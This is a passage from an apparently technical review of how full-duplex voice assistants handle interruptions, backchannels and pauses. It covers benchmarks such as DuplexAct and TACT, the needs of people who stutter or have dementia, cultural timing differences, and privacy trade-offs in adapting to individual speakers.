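| The exchange starts in the same way, but the assistant goes on to explain where to buy descaler while she tries to finish her sentence. | Competitive | Supplying the word was help. Carrying on takes a turn that she hadn't given up. |
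| The assistant is explaining how to descale a kettle. Halfway through a sentence, the user says "no, the coffee machine". | Competitive | She is correcting the subject, and the rest of the explanation is useless to her. |
| The assistant has reached the third step. The user says "right, right" over it. | Unclear | She may be following along, or she may know all this and want it to end. Her tone might settle it, or what she says next. |

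Listeners often disagree about such cases even when they can replay the whole recording. Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *DuplexAct*, built a benchmark of 4,691 test cases for full-duplex models and had five students check the labels on each case in a 10 per cent sample. Individual students accepted the label "direct interruption" in 81 per cent of their ratings and the backchannel label in 80 per cent, but only 73 per cent for backchannels that expressed doubt, such as "hmm?". A majority of the five nearly always accepted the label, but the students saw it before they judged, which probably raised agreement. Some of their doubts may have been about the language, since they were recruited through Wuhan University and were judging English speech. The sample also had only 19 interruptions.

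*Sequential organization of conversational activities*, an overview of work in conversation analysis, reports that Drummond found inconsistencies between studies of interruption in different disciplines. Drummond suggested that the category may be an idealisation, since no consistent wording is associated with it. A model that disagrees with a benchmark's labels in a few per cent of cases may therefore be classifying those cases as some human listeners would.

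### When the user talks over the assistant

When a user barges in by starting to speak while the assistant is talking, the assistant should stop if she says "stop" but keep talking if she only gives a backchannel such as "mhmm". Meeting only one of these requirements is easy, because an assistant could catch every interruption by stopping at every sound, or handle every backchannel correctly by never stopping.

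Commercial models in 2025 tended either to stop for both interruptions and backchannels (acknowledgements such as "mm-hm") or to carry on with their answers after both. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) played them overlapping speech and classified their reactions. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) lists the categories as responding to the overlap, resuming the earlier answer, signalling that the model hadn't heard properly, and saying something irrelevant or nothing. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to 78 per cent of interruptions and fell silent after 0.23 seconds, but it fell silent just as fast for backchannels. Gemini resumed its answer after 93 per cent of backchannels and Sonic after 98 per cent, but they also did so after 55 and 71 per cent of real interruptions, respectively.

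A test of interruptions alone can't detect this problem. *BayLing-Duplex* (Fang, Guo and Feng, 2026) reports that its model stopped speaking within two seconds of every interruption in a set of 199 artificial conversations, but it didn't test backchannels. The paper also notes that one poorly trained version scored 100 per cent because it hardly ever spoke and so had no speech to stop.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It*, tested BayLing-Duplex on both interruptions and backchannels. They used HumDial-FDBench, which has 1,500 recorded interruptions and 300 recorded backchannels in each of two languages, Chinese and English. The interruptions include questions, objections, requests to repeat something, changes of subject and requests to wait. A simulator waited for the model to start answering, played a recording 0.8 to 2.4 seconds later, and checked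 whether the model stopped within two seconds. The model stopped for 76 per cent of the interruptions and 79.5 per cent of the backchannels, so it reacted to the user's voice but showed no sign of distinguishing between the two. This is probably because Fang and colleagues had trained it on 200,000 examples of users interrupting and had not explored backchannels.

To separate a model's skill from its willingness to stop, Hu and colleagues borrow a measure from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. If I is the share of interruptions for which the model stops, B is the share of backchannels for which it stops, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then sensitivity is

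d′ = z(I) − z(B).

Making a model more likely to stop raises both I and B but, in theory, leaves d′ unchanged. d′ rises only when the model discriminates better. BayLing-Duplex had a d′ of −0.12, where zero means no discrimination.

| Model on HumDial-FDBench | Stops for interruptions | Stops for backchannels | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayLing-Duplex, as released | 76.0% | 79.5% | −0.12 |
| BayLing-Duplex, retrained | 95.7% | 22.4% | 2.46 |
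| Lychee-FD, as released | 85.3% | 50.5% | 1.04 |
| Lychee-FD, retrained | 95.9% | 12.8% | 2.87 |
| Moshi, as released | 47.2% | 27.1% | 0.53 |

The retraining used recorded examples of both kinds of overlap and lowered both kinds of error. But stopping for 22 per cent of backchannels is still a lot in a long answer. *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models* (Züfle, Polák and colleagues, 2026) used 137 minutes of human conversation in which 574 of 1,888 utterances were backchannels, or about one every 14 seconds. At that rate, a user would produce about four backchannels during a one-minute answer. If each were an independent risk, BayLing-Duplex would finish the answer without stopping 0.2 per cent of the time as released (0.205 to the power of 4) and 36 per cent of the time after retraining.

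Newer commercial models seem to do better. In DuplexAct, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking through 93.8 per cent of simple backchannels such as "uh-huh". At that rate, it would talk through the same minute without stopping 77 per cent of the time. All four commercial models tested, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba, stopped for every interruption. Dong and colleagues ran these tests in September 2026 and did not include GPT-Live.

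Both results are less impressive than they look. The interruption test has no deadline, so a model that ignored the user and finished its answer would pass. The commercial models took a median of 1.6 to 2.4 seconds to fall silent, which is a long time to talk over somebody. An open model, Raon-SpeechChat, took a median of 5.2 seconds and still passed 95 per cent of the time. The backchannel test checks only until one second after the user's sound ends and allows half a second of silence, so a model can pass if it talks through the "uh-huh" and goes quiet half a second later. This may partly explain why BayLing-Duplex held the floor through 96.6 per cent of backchannels in this test but only about 20 per cent in the test by Hu and colleagues, which measured over a longer period.

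Listeners also use some backchannels to request a change. Someone who says "hmm?" during a technical explanation doesn't want a turn to speak but probably wants a simpler explanation, and a quick "yeah, yeah" is often a hint to wrap up. Dong and colleagues tested both. On average, models correctly kept talking in more than 85 per cent of these cases, but when they did, they simplified the explanation only 5.7 per cent of the time and shortened it only 4.5 per cent of the time.

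The models did worst when the user turned to speak to someone else, for example to ask Marcus to switch off the projector. GPT-Realtime-2.1 kept talking in only 3.2 per cent of these cases. Dong and colleagues count stopping as an error because the remark wasn't addressed to the assistant. Schegloff's analysis partly supports this, because the rule of one speaker at a time applies within a single conversation and the remark to Marcus belongs to another. But a considerate person might well stop, because the listener is no longer listening. Dong and colleagues generated these cases artificially, so the label "keep talking" reflects their judgement rather than how people behaved in real conversations.

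After yielding to a real interruption, the assistant also has to respond to what the user said, for example by repeating the address if the user broke in with "Sorry, sent where?" The commercial models began a new reply in time in 78 to 97 per cent of cases, and 79 to 90 per cent of those replies properly addressed what the user had said. Stopping quickly doesn't guarantee a proper response. The model in *An LLM Is All You Need* stopped and replied sooner after an interruption than Moshi and another open model, Freeze-Omni, but responded to what the user had said less often than either.

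### Acknowledging the user without taking over

While the user is speaking, the assistant can say "mhmm" to show that it is following. Most models hardly ever make these sounds, which are called backchannels. In DuplexAct, the commercial models produced a suitable backchannel in 0.2 to 3.8 per cent of the cases where one was called for. A sound anywhere in the user's speech could count, but it had to be a real acknowledgement and express agreement or doubt as the case required. Raon-SpeechChat did best, at 31 per cent. Its developers had given it a special signal for backchannels and trained it specifically to use that signal.

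A low score on acknowledgements is much less serious than a low score on interruptions. A user whose assistant says nothing while she talks may wonder whether it is still connected, but she can finish her sentence. An assistant that readily acknowledges her may make her lose her turn to speak. Raon-SpeechChat stayed quiet in only 52 per cent of the cases where it should have waited, against 89 per cent or more for the commercial models, even though Dong and colleagues did not count sounds of up to three words against it.

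Züfle and colleagues found a similar drawback when they added backchannels to PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model from NVIDIA. They attached a small network that reads the model's internal state and estimates at every step the probability that a backchannel should start at the next step. When the estimate passes a threshold, the network triggers a backchannel and the main model generates the words. Lowering the threshold gives more backchannels. At the setting meant to match the human rate, PersonaPlex produced about twice as many as before on Full-Duplex-Bench, but it also took over in 63 per cent of recorded pauses, up from 44 per cent. At the setting that gave the most backchannels, it took over in 77 per cent.

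Some of those takeovers may have been acknowledgements, since the benchmark counts even "yeah, right" as a takeover. Adding the network doesn't always increase takeovers, either. When Züfle and colleagues added it to a smaller model, F-Actor, the takeover rate at the human-rate setting stayed at 30 per cent in recorded pauses and fell from 41 to 34 per cent in artificial ones.

People rated the model's backchannels about as appropriate as human ones. Züfle and colleagues took 35 short clips of human conversation, each with one backchannel, and made two more versions of each clip. In one, the model chose when to acknowledge the speaker. In the other, the researchers moved the original sound to a random point. Four people rated every version from 1 to 5 for appropriateness. The human backchannels averaged 4.34, the model's 4.37 and the randomly placed ones 3.77.

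The model matched people on this test, but random placement scored well above the middle of the scale, so a badly timed "mhmm" seems to bother listeners only a little. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately (0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were overhearing a conversation, and a speaker who is trying to remember a name may mind a badly timed "mhmm" more than they did.

### Turning overlapping speech into messages

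The difference between a backchannel and a turn still matters after the sound ends, because OpenAI's server has to rebuild separate messages from GPT-Live's continuous audio. The server does this using partial transcripts and timing, and has to decide when each message is final.

Uberti and Malkani describe a trade-off between freshness and certainty in deciding when the server should commit the transcript. Committing too early fragments the history and may leave the fragments in an unstable order, while waiting too long delays the transcript and every feature that needs it. OpenAI therefore keeps two versions. The screen shows a speculative one, which the server can still correct, and the analytics logs use a final one.

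OpenAI doesn't always show the assistant's "okay" as a separate message, and it prioritizes keeping a displayed answer coherent when the user speaks in the middle of it. Both choices are sensible for a readable transcript, which would be tiresome with an entry for every brief utterance.

They could still remove something important. Suppose the cleaner says that she'll mix the bleach with the vinegar, and the assistant says "okay" while she is still talking. The assistant may have meant only that it was following, but she could reasonably take the "okay" as approval. If the server leaves it out, anyone who reviews the conversation will see the dangerous plan but not the assistant's apparent endorsement. Safety systems that rely on separate messages will miss it too. Keeping the original timing of every sound alongside the readable version would avoid this, but would require some extra storage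 and reduce privacy somewhat.

When a user says "no" while the assistant is answering, she might be correcting it or talking to a child. A transcript that shows the answer as one uninterrupted block makes it harder to tell which part she was objecting to.

### Fillers and opening phrases

A backchannel encourages the user to keep talking, whereas a filler, such as "let me see" after a question, lets the assistant take and hold the floor while it prepares an answer. Some words can serve either purpose, so "I see" might tell the user to go on or signal that a reply is coming.

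In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation*, Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) compared fixed fillers with short phrases made to fit each request. On three weekdays in January 2026, they had a small humanoid robot give directions in a Japanese shopping mall. At randomly assigned times, the robot began its answers with a fixed filler such as "yeah" or "I see", with a phrase that fitted the request, or with neither.

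To say such a phrase in time, the robot has to start preparing it before the user finishes. One model processes the transcript as it comes in and estimates when the user's intention has become predictable. A small language model then generates the opening phrase, while Voice Activity Projection, the audio-based predictor described earlier, determines when the robot says it. A larger model generates the full answer once the transcript is complete. If a visitor says "McDonald's would be nice", the robot can prepare "The burger shop..." as soon as it has the name. Okafuji and colleagues limited these phrases to ten Japanese characters and ruled out new facts, suggestions and strong agreement, so that a wrong guess would do little harm.

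| Robot's opening | Responses | Mean delay before it spoke | Mean gap before the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 2.45 s | none |
| Fixed filler | 188 | 0.94 s | 0.74 s |
| Phrase fitted to the request | 251 | 1.15 s | 0.43 s |

Both kinds of opening cut the initial silence by more than half. The fixed filler came slightly sooner, as expected for a phrase written in advance, but a longer silence followed it before the answer.

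The table doesn't show that people got their answers sooner. With a fitted phrase, the two silences total 1.58 seconds, not counting the phrase itself. If the phrase lasted more than about 0.87 seconds, the full answer began no earlier than it would have without one. The robot made the wait less noticeable, which is worth doing, but a visitor in a hurry might not value that.

Okafuji and colleagues collected 30 questionnaires from visitors for each version and found no significant differences in ratings of pace, naturalness, appropriateness or satisfaction. They warn that a sample of this size can't show that the versions were equally good.

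Starting early also produced mistakes. The three authors judged 20 of the 251 fitted phrases (about 8 per cent) to be breakdowns. Ten were cut-off fragments and eight were vague questions, as when someone asked where UNIQLO was and the robot replied, "Are you looking for something?" A fixed "I see" avoids these mistakes. It is also safer if the robot has misjudged the end of the turn, because a user who was only pausing can hear it as an acknowledgement and carry on. The robot should then drop the answer it was preparing, but this one didn't support barge-in.

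## Timing that depends on the speaker

A one-second silence can mean that the speaker has finished, is stuck on a word, or always talks slowly. A listener who knows the speaker can often tell which. An assistant that doesn't know the speaker has to rely on default timing, which in current systems largely reflects the habits of fluent English speakers. The recorded tests in Full-Duplex-Bench, for example, all come from video calls in English.

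### Languages and communities

Average response times differ only slightly between languages. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009) tested anthropologists' reports of large cultural differences. They measured how soon people answered yes-or-no questions in ten languages, some spoken by millions and some by small indigenous communities. The average gap was 208 ms, ranging from 7 ms for Japanese speakers to 469 ms for Danish speakers, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. In every language, a "yes" came sooner than a "no", and people answered sooner when the questioner was looking at them.

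Stivers and colleagues concluded that speakers of all ten languages avoid overlap and keep gaps short, differing only in degree. They think people are so sensitive to tempo that a small difference can feel like a completely different way of talking. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found a shorter average gap of 59 ms.

These figures describe how quickly listeners reply. To avoid cutting people off, an assistant also has to allow for the pauses speakers make within a turn. These pauses may vary little between languages too. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* reports a median pause of 0.50 seconds in Turkish, almost the same as the 0.51 seconds that Jiang and colleagues measured in English. An assistant that speaks after a fixed length of silence would have to wait 1.38 seconds to interrupt at most one in ten of the Turkish pauses.

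An end-of-turn detector trained on one language can also work in others. In *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) trained a small classifier on telephone calls in one of five languages (English, Spanish, German, Mandarin or Japanese), then tested it on the other four with the same threshold. The threshold was set to give false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, and the rate in the new languages was between 3.5 and 6.5 per cent. Mandarin transferred about as well as the others, although they had expected it to be difficult because it uses pitch to distinguish words and so might be less able to use pitch to mark the end of a turn.

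However, the test provides little evidence about slow speakers. Sharon and colleagues counted any silence of more than half a second as the end of a turn, even if the speaker then went on, so a detector that fired there was scored as correct. They also left out turns that ended in overlap, which were about 40 per cent of the total in English and 55 per cent in Japanese. Their result therefore covers clean handovers but not the long pauses that cause most of the trouble.

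In some conversations, silences are much longer than any of these averages. Gardner and Mushin (2015), in *Expanded transition spaces*, studied elderly women speaking Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, together with a local creole and Aboriginal English. About half of the silences in the recordings lasted more than 0.9 seconds. The average gap between a question and its answer was 0.75 seconds, more than 1.5 times the Danish average. When no particular person was due to speak, silences of several seconds were common and the women didn't treat them as a problem. In one exchange, a woman tells the other two to hurry up so that they can leave. Neither gets up, but one agrees after 1.2 seconds and the other after another 2.4 seconds.

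Gardner and Mushin disagree with earlier researchers who suggested that Aboriginal speakers follow different rules, in which people "broadcast" their talk to everyone present. The women in Gardner and Mushin's study answered when someone chose them as the next speaker, started at points where the previous speaker might have finished, and sometimes replied with no gap, but they differed in how long they were prepared to wait.

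Gardner and Mushin also doubt that culture explains the waiting. They found similar silences among white Australian couples at home in the evening or on a long drive, including one of 4.3 seconds after a question. The Garrwa women had known each other for most of their lives and were sitting on a porch with nothing urgent to do. Stivers and colleagues, by contrast, attribute differences in average timing to each culture's sense of what counts as a delay. The two explanations are compatible, since people in some communities may have more time to talk with nothing urgent to do. But comparing a few friends with a few couples can't show how much each explanation contributes.

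Gardner and Mushin's explanation is more useful for an assistant because it suggests matching the pace of the current conversation rather than relying on the user's language or ethnic group. The same person may want long silences after dinner and quick answers when she is late for work.

An assistant with the wrong default could also misread the user's answers. Levinson and Torreira cite experiments in which gaps of 600 ms or more led listeners to infer that an answer would be unwelcome. If an assistant asks one of the Garrwa speakers whether to book a taxi, and she says yes after her usual 0.75 seconds, it should not treat the pause as a sign of doubt.

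### Overlap that shows interest

In some groups, people talk over each other to show that they are interested. The linguist Deborah Tannen described this in *Conversational Style* (1984), a study of a Thanksgiving dinner that she attended and recorded in California. The guests from New York talked fast, left short gaps and often started before the other person had finished. Among themselves, they took this as enthusiasm. The Californians and an Englishwoman at the table tended to wait for a clear opening, so they had trouble getting a turn to speak. Tannen called the New Yorkers' style "high-involvement" and the others' "high-considerateness". She argued that each style works well among people who share it.

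Neither one dinner among friends nor the comparison of ten languages establishes how common each style is. Languagehat's *the universal gap*, a blog discussion, quotes an article that mentions anecdotes of "virtually simultaneous speech among New York Jews" and says Stivers and colleagues saw nothing like it. But they didn't sample that community, and the average gap before an answer to a yes-or-no question wouldn't show how people behave while someone tells a story. *The Origin of Protoconversation* cites other research in which female friends were more likely to overlap or to leave no gap.

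Tannen's distinction applies both when the assistant is speaking and when it is listening. A high-involvement user who says "oh, that's what my sister did!" during an answer may want the assistant to carry on, and an assistant that stopped at every such remark would be tiring to talk to. While she is talking, an assistant that makes no sound until she finishes may seem bored. A high-considerateness user might find such sounds pushy, so no single rate of overlap would suit both users.

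### Speakers whom voice assistants cut off

A bad default does more harm to people who can't easily change how they speak. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (Lea, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, surveyed 61 people who stutter. Twenty-five said that voice assistants cut them off often or always. The usual explanation was that the assistant had mistaken a pause or a block, when the speaker can't get the next sound out, for the end of the command. One person said of a smart speaker that cut in at the slightest hesitation, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." A detector that cuts in too soon can therefore cause more of the pauses that it handles badly.

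The Apple team also recorded 91 people who stutter giving commands in their own words, typically about six words long. They ran the recordings through an Apple detector that already used words as well as silence, with a threshold that cut off 3 per cent of commands from the general population. In the test group of 41 people with moderate or severe stutters, the detector cut off 23.8 per cent of commands on average, and more than half of the commands from seven people.

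The team then used the recordings of the other 50 people to find a higher threshold for each severity of stutter, aiming to bring the rate down to 3 per cent. The table gives the results for the test group.

| Threshold set for | Commands cut off | Median delay after the speaker finished |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s |
| Mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s |
| Moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s |
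| Severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s |

The first increase is worthwhile. It adds about 1.2 seconds to every command and prevents 19 cut-offs per hundred commands, or roughly 6 seconds of extra waiting for each one prevented. Repeating a command takes about that long, and most of those surveyed said speaking took them some physical effort. The next increase adds about 22 seconds of waiting for each cut-off prevented, and the last adds about 54. Few users would want the highest threshold unless they block very often, which is a good reason to let them choose. Lea and colleagues suggest offering a few settings that people can opt into.

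These results come from recordings, so no user experienced the longer delays. A user who hears nothing for two seconds may think the assistant didn't hear her and start again, but a user who no longer expects to be interrupted may stutter less. The detector also dates from 2022, and newer ones may do better.

Some phones avoid the problem by letting the user hold down a button while speaking. All 27 survey participants with such a device found this useful, and several said it made them feel less rushed. A button helps less when the device is a smart speaker across the room or the user's hands are covered in bleach.

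Evidence about other groups is thinner. Lea and colleagues expect longer waits to help people with expressive aphasia, a language disorder that makes words slow to come, but they didn't test this. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Thirty had normal cognition, 28 had mild cognitive impairment and 25 had dementia. Those with dementia spoke more slowly, and the speech recogniser's word error rate was 32 per cent for them, against about 12 per cent for those with normal cognition.

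Cohn and colleagues recommend that assistants wait longer for people with dementia. That seems sensible, but they didn't measure how often a detector cut anyone off. The speakers with dementia spent a smaller share of each command in silence than the others did, perhaps because they paused less after saying "Alexa". The participants read their commands, so they didn't have to search for words, and the recordings probably miss the longest pauses. The study had no younger participants, so it can't show how much ageing alone changes people's timing.

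*Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025) explains that people with dementia may also struggle to predict when the other person will finish speaking, and so may leave longer gaps and overlap more. An assistant could mistake that overlap for a deliberate interruption and abandon an answer the user still wanted.

Second-language speakers tend to pause in the middle of clauses, according to research cited in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026). A detector that uses words should therefore suit them better than a timer, as long as it recognises the words.

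Developers could also test assistants on simulated learners. Obi, Yoshikawa and colleagues trained full-duplex models on interviews with language learners at different levels in *Reproducing Proficiency-Conditioned Dialogue Features with Full-duplex Spoken Dialogue Models* (2026). The models partly reproduced how reaction time and fluency vary with proficiency. A developer could use such models to measure how often an assistant interrupts beginners before real beginners use it.

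### TACT: a benchmark that takes account of intent

Ordinary benchmarks treat a silence the same way whoever produces it, so they can't show whether an assistant adapts to different speakers. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure*, built a benchmark called TACT (Theory-of-mind Aware Conversational Timing) to test this. They argue that the right moment to speak depends on what the speaker is trying to do, and that a listener often needs to know the speaker's habits to recognize what that is.

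TACT has 9,728 episodes totalling 73.2 hours. Most come from five public collections of recorded conversation, and about 8 per cent are synthetic. Each episode leads up to a decision point, such as the end of a turn or a pause of at least 0.6 seconds. The history before that point averages 3.2 minutes. The model receives audio of the speaker's side of the conversation and a profile of the speaker's habits. The benchmark records when the model starts to speak within a window from 2 seconds before the decision point to 5 seconds after it.

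The profile summarises how quickly the speaker usually replies, how long she pauses, how well she tolerates silence, how often she gives and invites backchannels, and how fast she talks. It comes from other episodes with the same speaker, about 15 minutes of material on average.

At least three annotators assigned each episode to one of six intents. They could see the context, the profile and what the other person in the recording did. They also rated how acceptable silence would be. The examples in the table are made up. The last column gives the median time between the end of the turn and the start of a response, among people who respond. Three of those medians come directly from the paper, and the other three follow from the curves that Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted.

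| Speaker's intent | Example | Share of episodes | Silence acceptable | Median start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking an answer | "Which shelf is the descaler on?" | 31.6% | 5% | 0.35 s |
| Holding the floor | "So what I'll do next is..." | 18.2% | 90% | 3.0 s |
| Inviting reflection | "Was I wrong to leave that job?" | 16.1% | 40% | 1.9 s |
| Inviting a contribution | "I need the, um, the stuff for limescale" | 15.3% | 45% | 0.15 s before the end |
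| Abandoning the turn | "I was going to... oh, never mind" | 9.6% | 50% | 2.6 s |
| Asking rhetorically | "Who designs a tap like this?" | 9.2% | 85% | 2.6 s |

Annotators sometimes disagree about the intent (their agreement was 0.73, where 1 is perfect), so TACT assigns a probability to each of the six intents. The annotators' labels contribute 70 per cent of that probability and a language model's judgement 30 per cent. Context alone left the intent unclear in 38 per cent of episodes, and adding the profile resolved more than half of those.

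To score timing, TACT compares the model's start time with a curve that shows how many people would have started by each moment. Suppose the intent is certain. Let β be the probability that a person stays silent, and F(t) the share of those who do respond who have started by time t. The share of all people who have started by time t is then

H(t) = (1 − β) F(t).

Let x(t) be 0 until the model starts speaking and 1 from then on. The penalty at each moment is (H(t) − x(t))². TACT adds up the penalties over the seven seconds, giving more weight to moments when people commonly start speaking. It then rescales the total and subtracts it from 1.

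For example, the penalty three seconds after a turn for a model that is still silent depends on whether the speaker was seeking an answer or holding the floor. If the speaker was seeking an answer, β is 0.05 and nearly everyone who would respond has done so, so H is 0.95 and the penalty is 0.90. If the speaker was holding the floor, β is 0.90 and only half of the remaining 10 per cent have started, so H is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.0025. For a model that has already started speaking, the two penalties are swapped.

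The 5 and 90 per cent figures are the annotators' average ratings of how acceptable silence is. Shamsaie and Modarressi use them as the probability that a person would stay silent, which isn't quite the same. After rhetorical questions, for example, annotators rated silence 85 per cent acceptable, but people in the recordings stayed silent only 74 per cent of the time.

TACT has a separate score for overlapping speech. The penalty for interrupting grows with the length of the overlap and shrinks if the speaker sounded nearly finished. A single interruption scores e^(−1.2(1 − c)d), where c is the estimated probability that the speaker was finished and d is the length of the overlap in seconds. Talking over someone for one second scores 0.34 when c is 0.1 and 0.89 when c is 0.9. Backchannels carry no penalty. A third component compares the length of the model's response with human ones.

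### What TACT found

The final score averages results from four kinds of episode: pauses, backchannels, smooth handovers and interruptions. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested eleven systems, not including GPT-Live. They also ranked the systems by the binary scores that Full-Duplex-Bench uses, which are takeover rates and delays.

| System | Pause episodes | Overall score | Rank on TACT | Rank on binary scores |
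|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 0.52 | 0.46 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 0.45 | 0.44 | 3 | 1 |
| PersonaPlex | 0.40 | 0.38 | 5 | 5 |
| Moshi | 0.22 | 0.30 | 10 | 2 |
| Never responding | 0.42 | 0.18 | not ranked | not ranked |
| People | 0.84 | 0.86 | not ranked | not ranked |

The best model scored 0.47 and people scored 0.86. The models' main fault was answering quickly whatever the speaker was doing. People replied within a second to 78 per cent of turns where the speaker wanted an answer, but to only 12 per cent of those that invited reflection and 7 per cent of rhetorical questions. Moshi replied that quickly to at least 95 per cent of each type. Its speed put it second on the binary scores but was also much of the reason it came tenth on TACT. In pause episodes, a system that never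 spoke would have scored higher than both Moshi and PersonaPlex.

The models were also too late when an early response would have helped. When a speaker invited a contribution, people began while she was still talking in 63 per cent of cases. PersonaPlex did so in 14 per cent and the other models in less than 6 per cent. Where people gave a backchannel of about a second, the models typically talked for more than eight seconds.

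None of the models made real use of the speaker's profile. Shamsaie and Modarressi swapped each profile for one from someone with opposite habits and measured how much the model's start times changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap between the two sets). The figure was 0.23 for people and at most 0.024 for any model, and no model's score changed by more than 0.01.

Nobody had trained these models to use a profile, so this doesn't show that models can't adapt. Most received the profile as a written summary. Moshi received it through the text stream meant for its own words, and unsurprisingly its timing didn't change. Training with profiles might well change the result.

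TACT's rankings match those of human judges much more closely than the older scores' rankings do. Five people judged the responses in 1,280 episodes, and Shamsaie and Modarressi compared the rankings across 88 combinations of system and condition. The correlation with the human rankings was 0.81 for TACT, 0.46 for the binary scores and 0.39 for speed alone. A binary score that accounted for intent reached 0.62, so knowing the intent and scoring the exact timing both help. Without speaker profiles, TACT's correlation fell to 0.71.

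### Whether human timing is the right target

A high TACT score means that a model's timing resembles that of the people in the recordings. The agreement with judges suggests that onlookers also find such timing appropriate, but the people whom the assistant interrupts may not.

The formula can reward something other than human timing. For a single response, the penalty is smallest at the moment when half of all people would have started. A machine that always started at that moment would outscore real people, whose timing varies. When a speaker invites a contribution, only 55 per cent of people respond, and 72 per cent of those start before the turn ends, so about 40 per cent of all people have started by then. The best-scoring moment therefore comes slightly after the turn, and a model tuned to maximise its timing score would learn to avoid the helpful overlap that Shamsaie and Modarressi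 want to encourage. Their proof that only human timing earns the maximum score compares whole distributions of start times, not single responses.

Shamsaie and Modarressi fitted the timing curves to English conversations only. People's scores hardly vary with the speaker's background, but the best model scores 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans. TACT can reveal that difference, but it may not reveal that the curves themselves are wrong for a community with different habits. Shamsaie and Modarressi have released the method for refitting the curves.

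People who stutter are the clearest case against copying human listeners. One of the Apple participants complained that a voice assistant was doing what people already did to her: "I have to deal with people often trying to speak for me". Many listeners in recorded conversations would finish her sentence, and a model that matched them perfectly would do it too. An assistant should give her more time to finish than people usually do, which a machine can easily manage.

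An assistant that matches human timing can also stay quiet when it should speak. The cleaner who is listing her next steps is holding the floor, so silence scores almost full marks, even if her next step is to mix bleach with vinegar. TACT includes urgent clarifications among the contributions that should be made while the other person is still talking, but it classifies each turn by what the speaker is doing, and she isn't inviting a correction. Human timing is a good default for ordinary talk between people who find talking easy, but it shouldn't be the limit of what an assistant aims for.

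### Adapting without building a profile

Adapting to each speaker would help people whom the default timing serves badly, but a detailed record of someone's timing can reveal a lot about them. TACT's profiles include pause lengths, reply times and speech rate, all of which can change with dementia. *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots* describes a robot that measures overlapping speech during a conversation because it may be a sign of cognitive decline. An assistant that stores such measurements to decide how long to wait is also storing possible evidence about the user's health, even if nobody meant to collect it.

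Most of the benefit may not require a history of the user's pauses. In the Apple study, a threshold chosen for people with mild stutters reduced the rate of cut-offs from 23.8 to 4.9 per cent among people with more severe stutters, without any information about the individual. A stored setting to wait longer still reveals something about the user, but far less than a history of every pause. The user also knows about the setting and can change it.

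A fixed setting works less well when a user's speech changes. Of the 61 people Apple surveyed, 40 said their speech varied from day to day and 34 said it varied within a day. A detailed profile would have the same problem if it were built from a week of unusually fluent speech. Adjusting during the conversation, as LiveKit's running average does, copes better with these changes, but it starts from the default and may cut the user off several times before it adapts. Cohn and colleagues point out that people who meet errors early on are less likely to keep using a system, even if it improves.

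The two methods work well together because the user's own setting can protect her from the first sentence onward, and the assistant can then adjust to the day's conversation and discard what it has measured. When longer-term learning is useful, such as when someone's dementia progresses, Cohn and colleagues suggest light adaptation on the user's own device. This keeps the audio private but allows smaller changes to the model than adaptation on a company's servers. They also want users to control whether caregivers can hear the recordings. That control is harder to give to the people who would benefit most from a longer wait, because they may need a caregiver to find the setting for them, and that caregiver may want the recordings.

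A detailed profile might still work better than a simple setting. An assistant could use it to recognize that one user's trailing "so..." is a request for help, while another's means that she is thinking. TACT shows that such information helps evaluators judge timing, but no model it tested used the information to treat anyone better. Until a model does, there is little reason to keep a permanent record of how someone hesitates.

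## How timing is trained

Full-duplex models first learn when to speak by imitating recorded conversations. Developers can then adjust that timing with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, or with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses. These methods reward different things, so a model's habits depend on which ones its developer used and on what data.

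### Imitating recorded calls

The recordings usually have each speaker on a separate channel. The model treats one channel as the user's and learns to predict the other, one 80 ms step at a time. The recordings include silences and murmurs, so the model learns the rhythm of the conversation along with the words. NVIDIA describes PersonaPlex as learning when to pause, interrupt or backchannel as well as what to say.

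At each step, the model gets a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what the person in the recording did next. This penalises bad timing only weakly, so the model can reduce its penalty far more by predicting words better than by learning to wait. A model with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly starting to speak at each of the 25 steps in the cleaner's two-second pause would cut her off about 22 per cent of the time, but its penalty for the whole pause would be only 25 × −ln 0.99, or about 0.25. Giving a single unusual word a probability of 1 in 1,000 would add a penalty of 6.9.

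The penalty also doesn't depend on how late the model would reply. If the person in the recording replies at a step where the model assigned a low probability to replying, the penalty at that step is the same whether the model would have replied a tenth of a second or three seconds later.

During training, each step also continues from what the person did, even when the model would have done something else. In use, the model has to continue from its own actions, including its mistakes. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that these limits of imitation may explain why current models leave long silences and start at bad moments. *FLEXI* (2025), a benchmark for full-duplex models, attributes Moshi's short delays largely to its starting before the user has finished.

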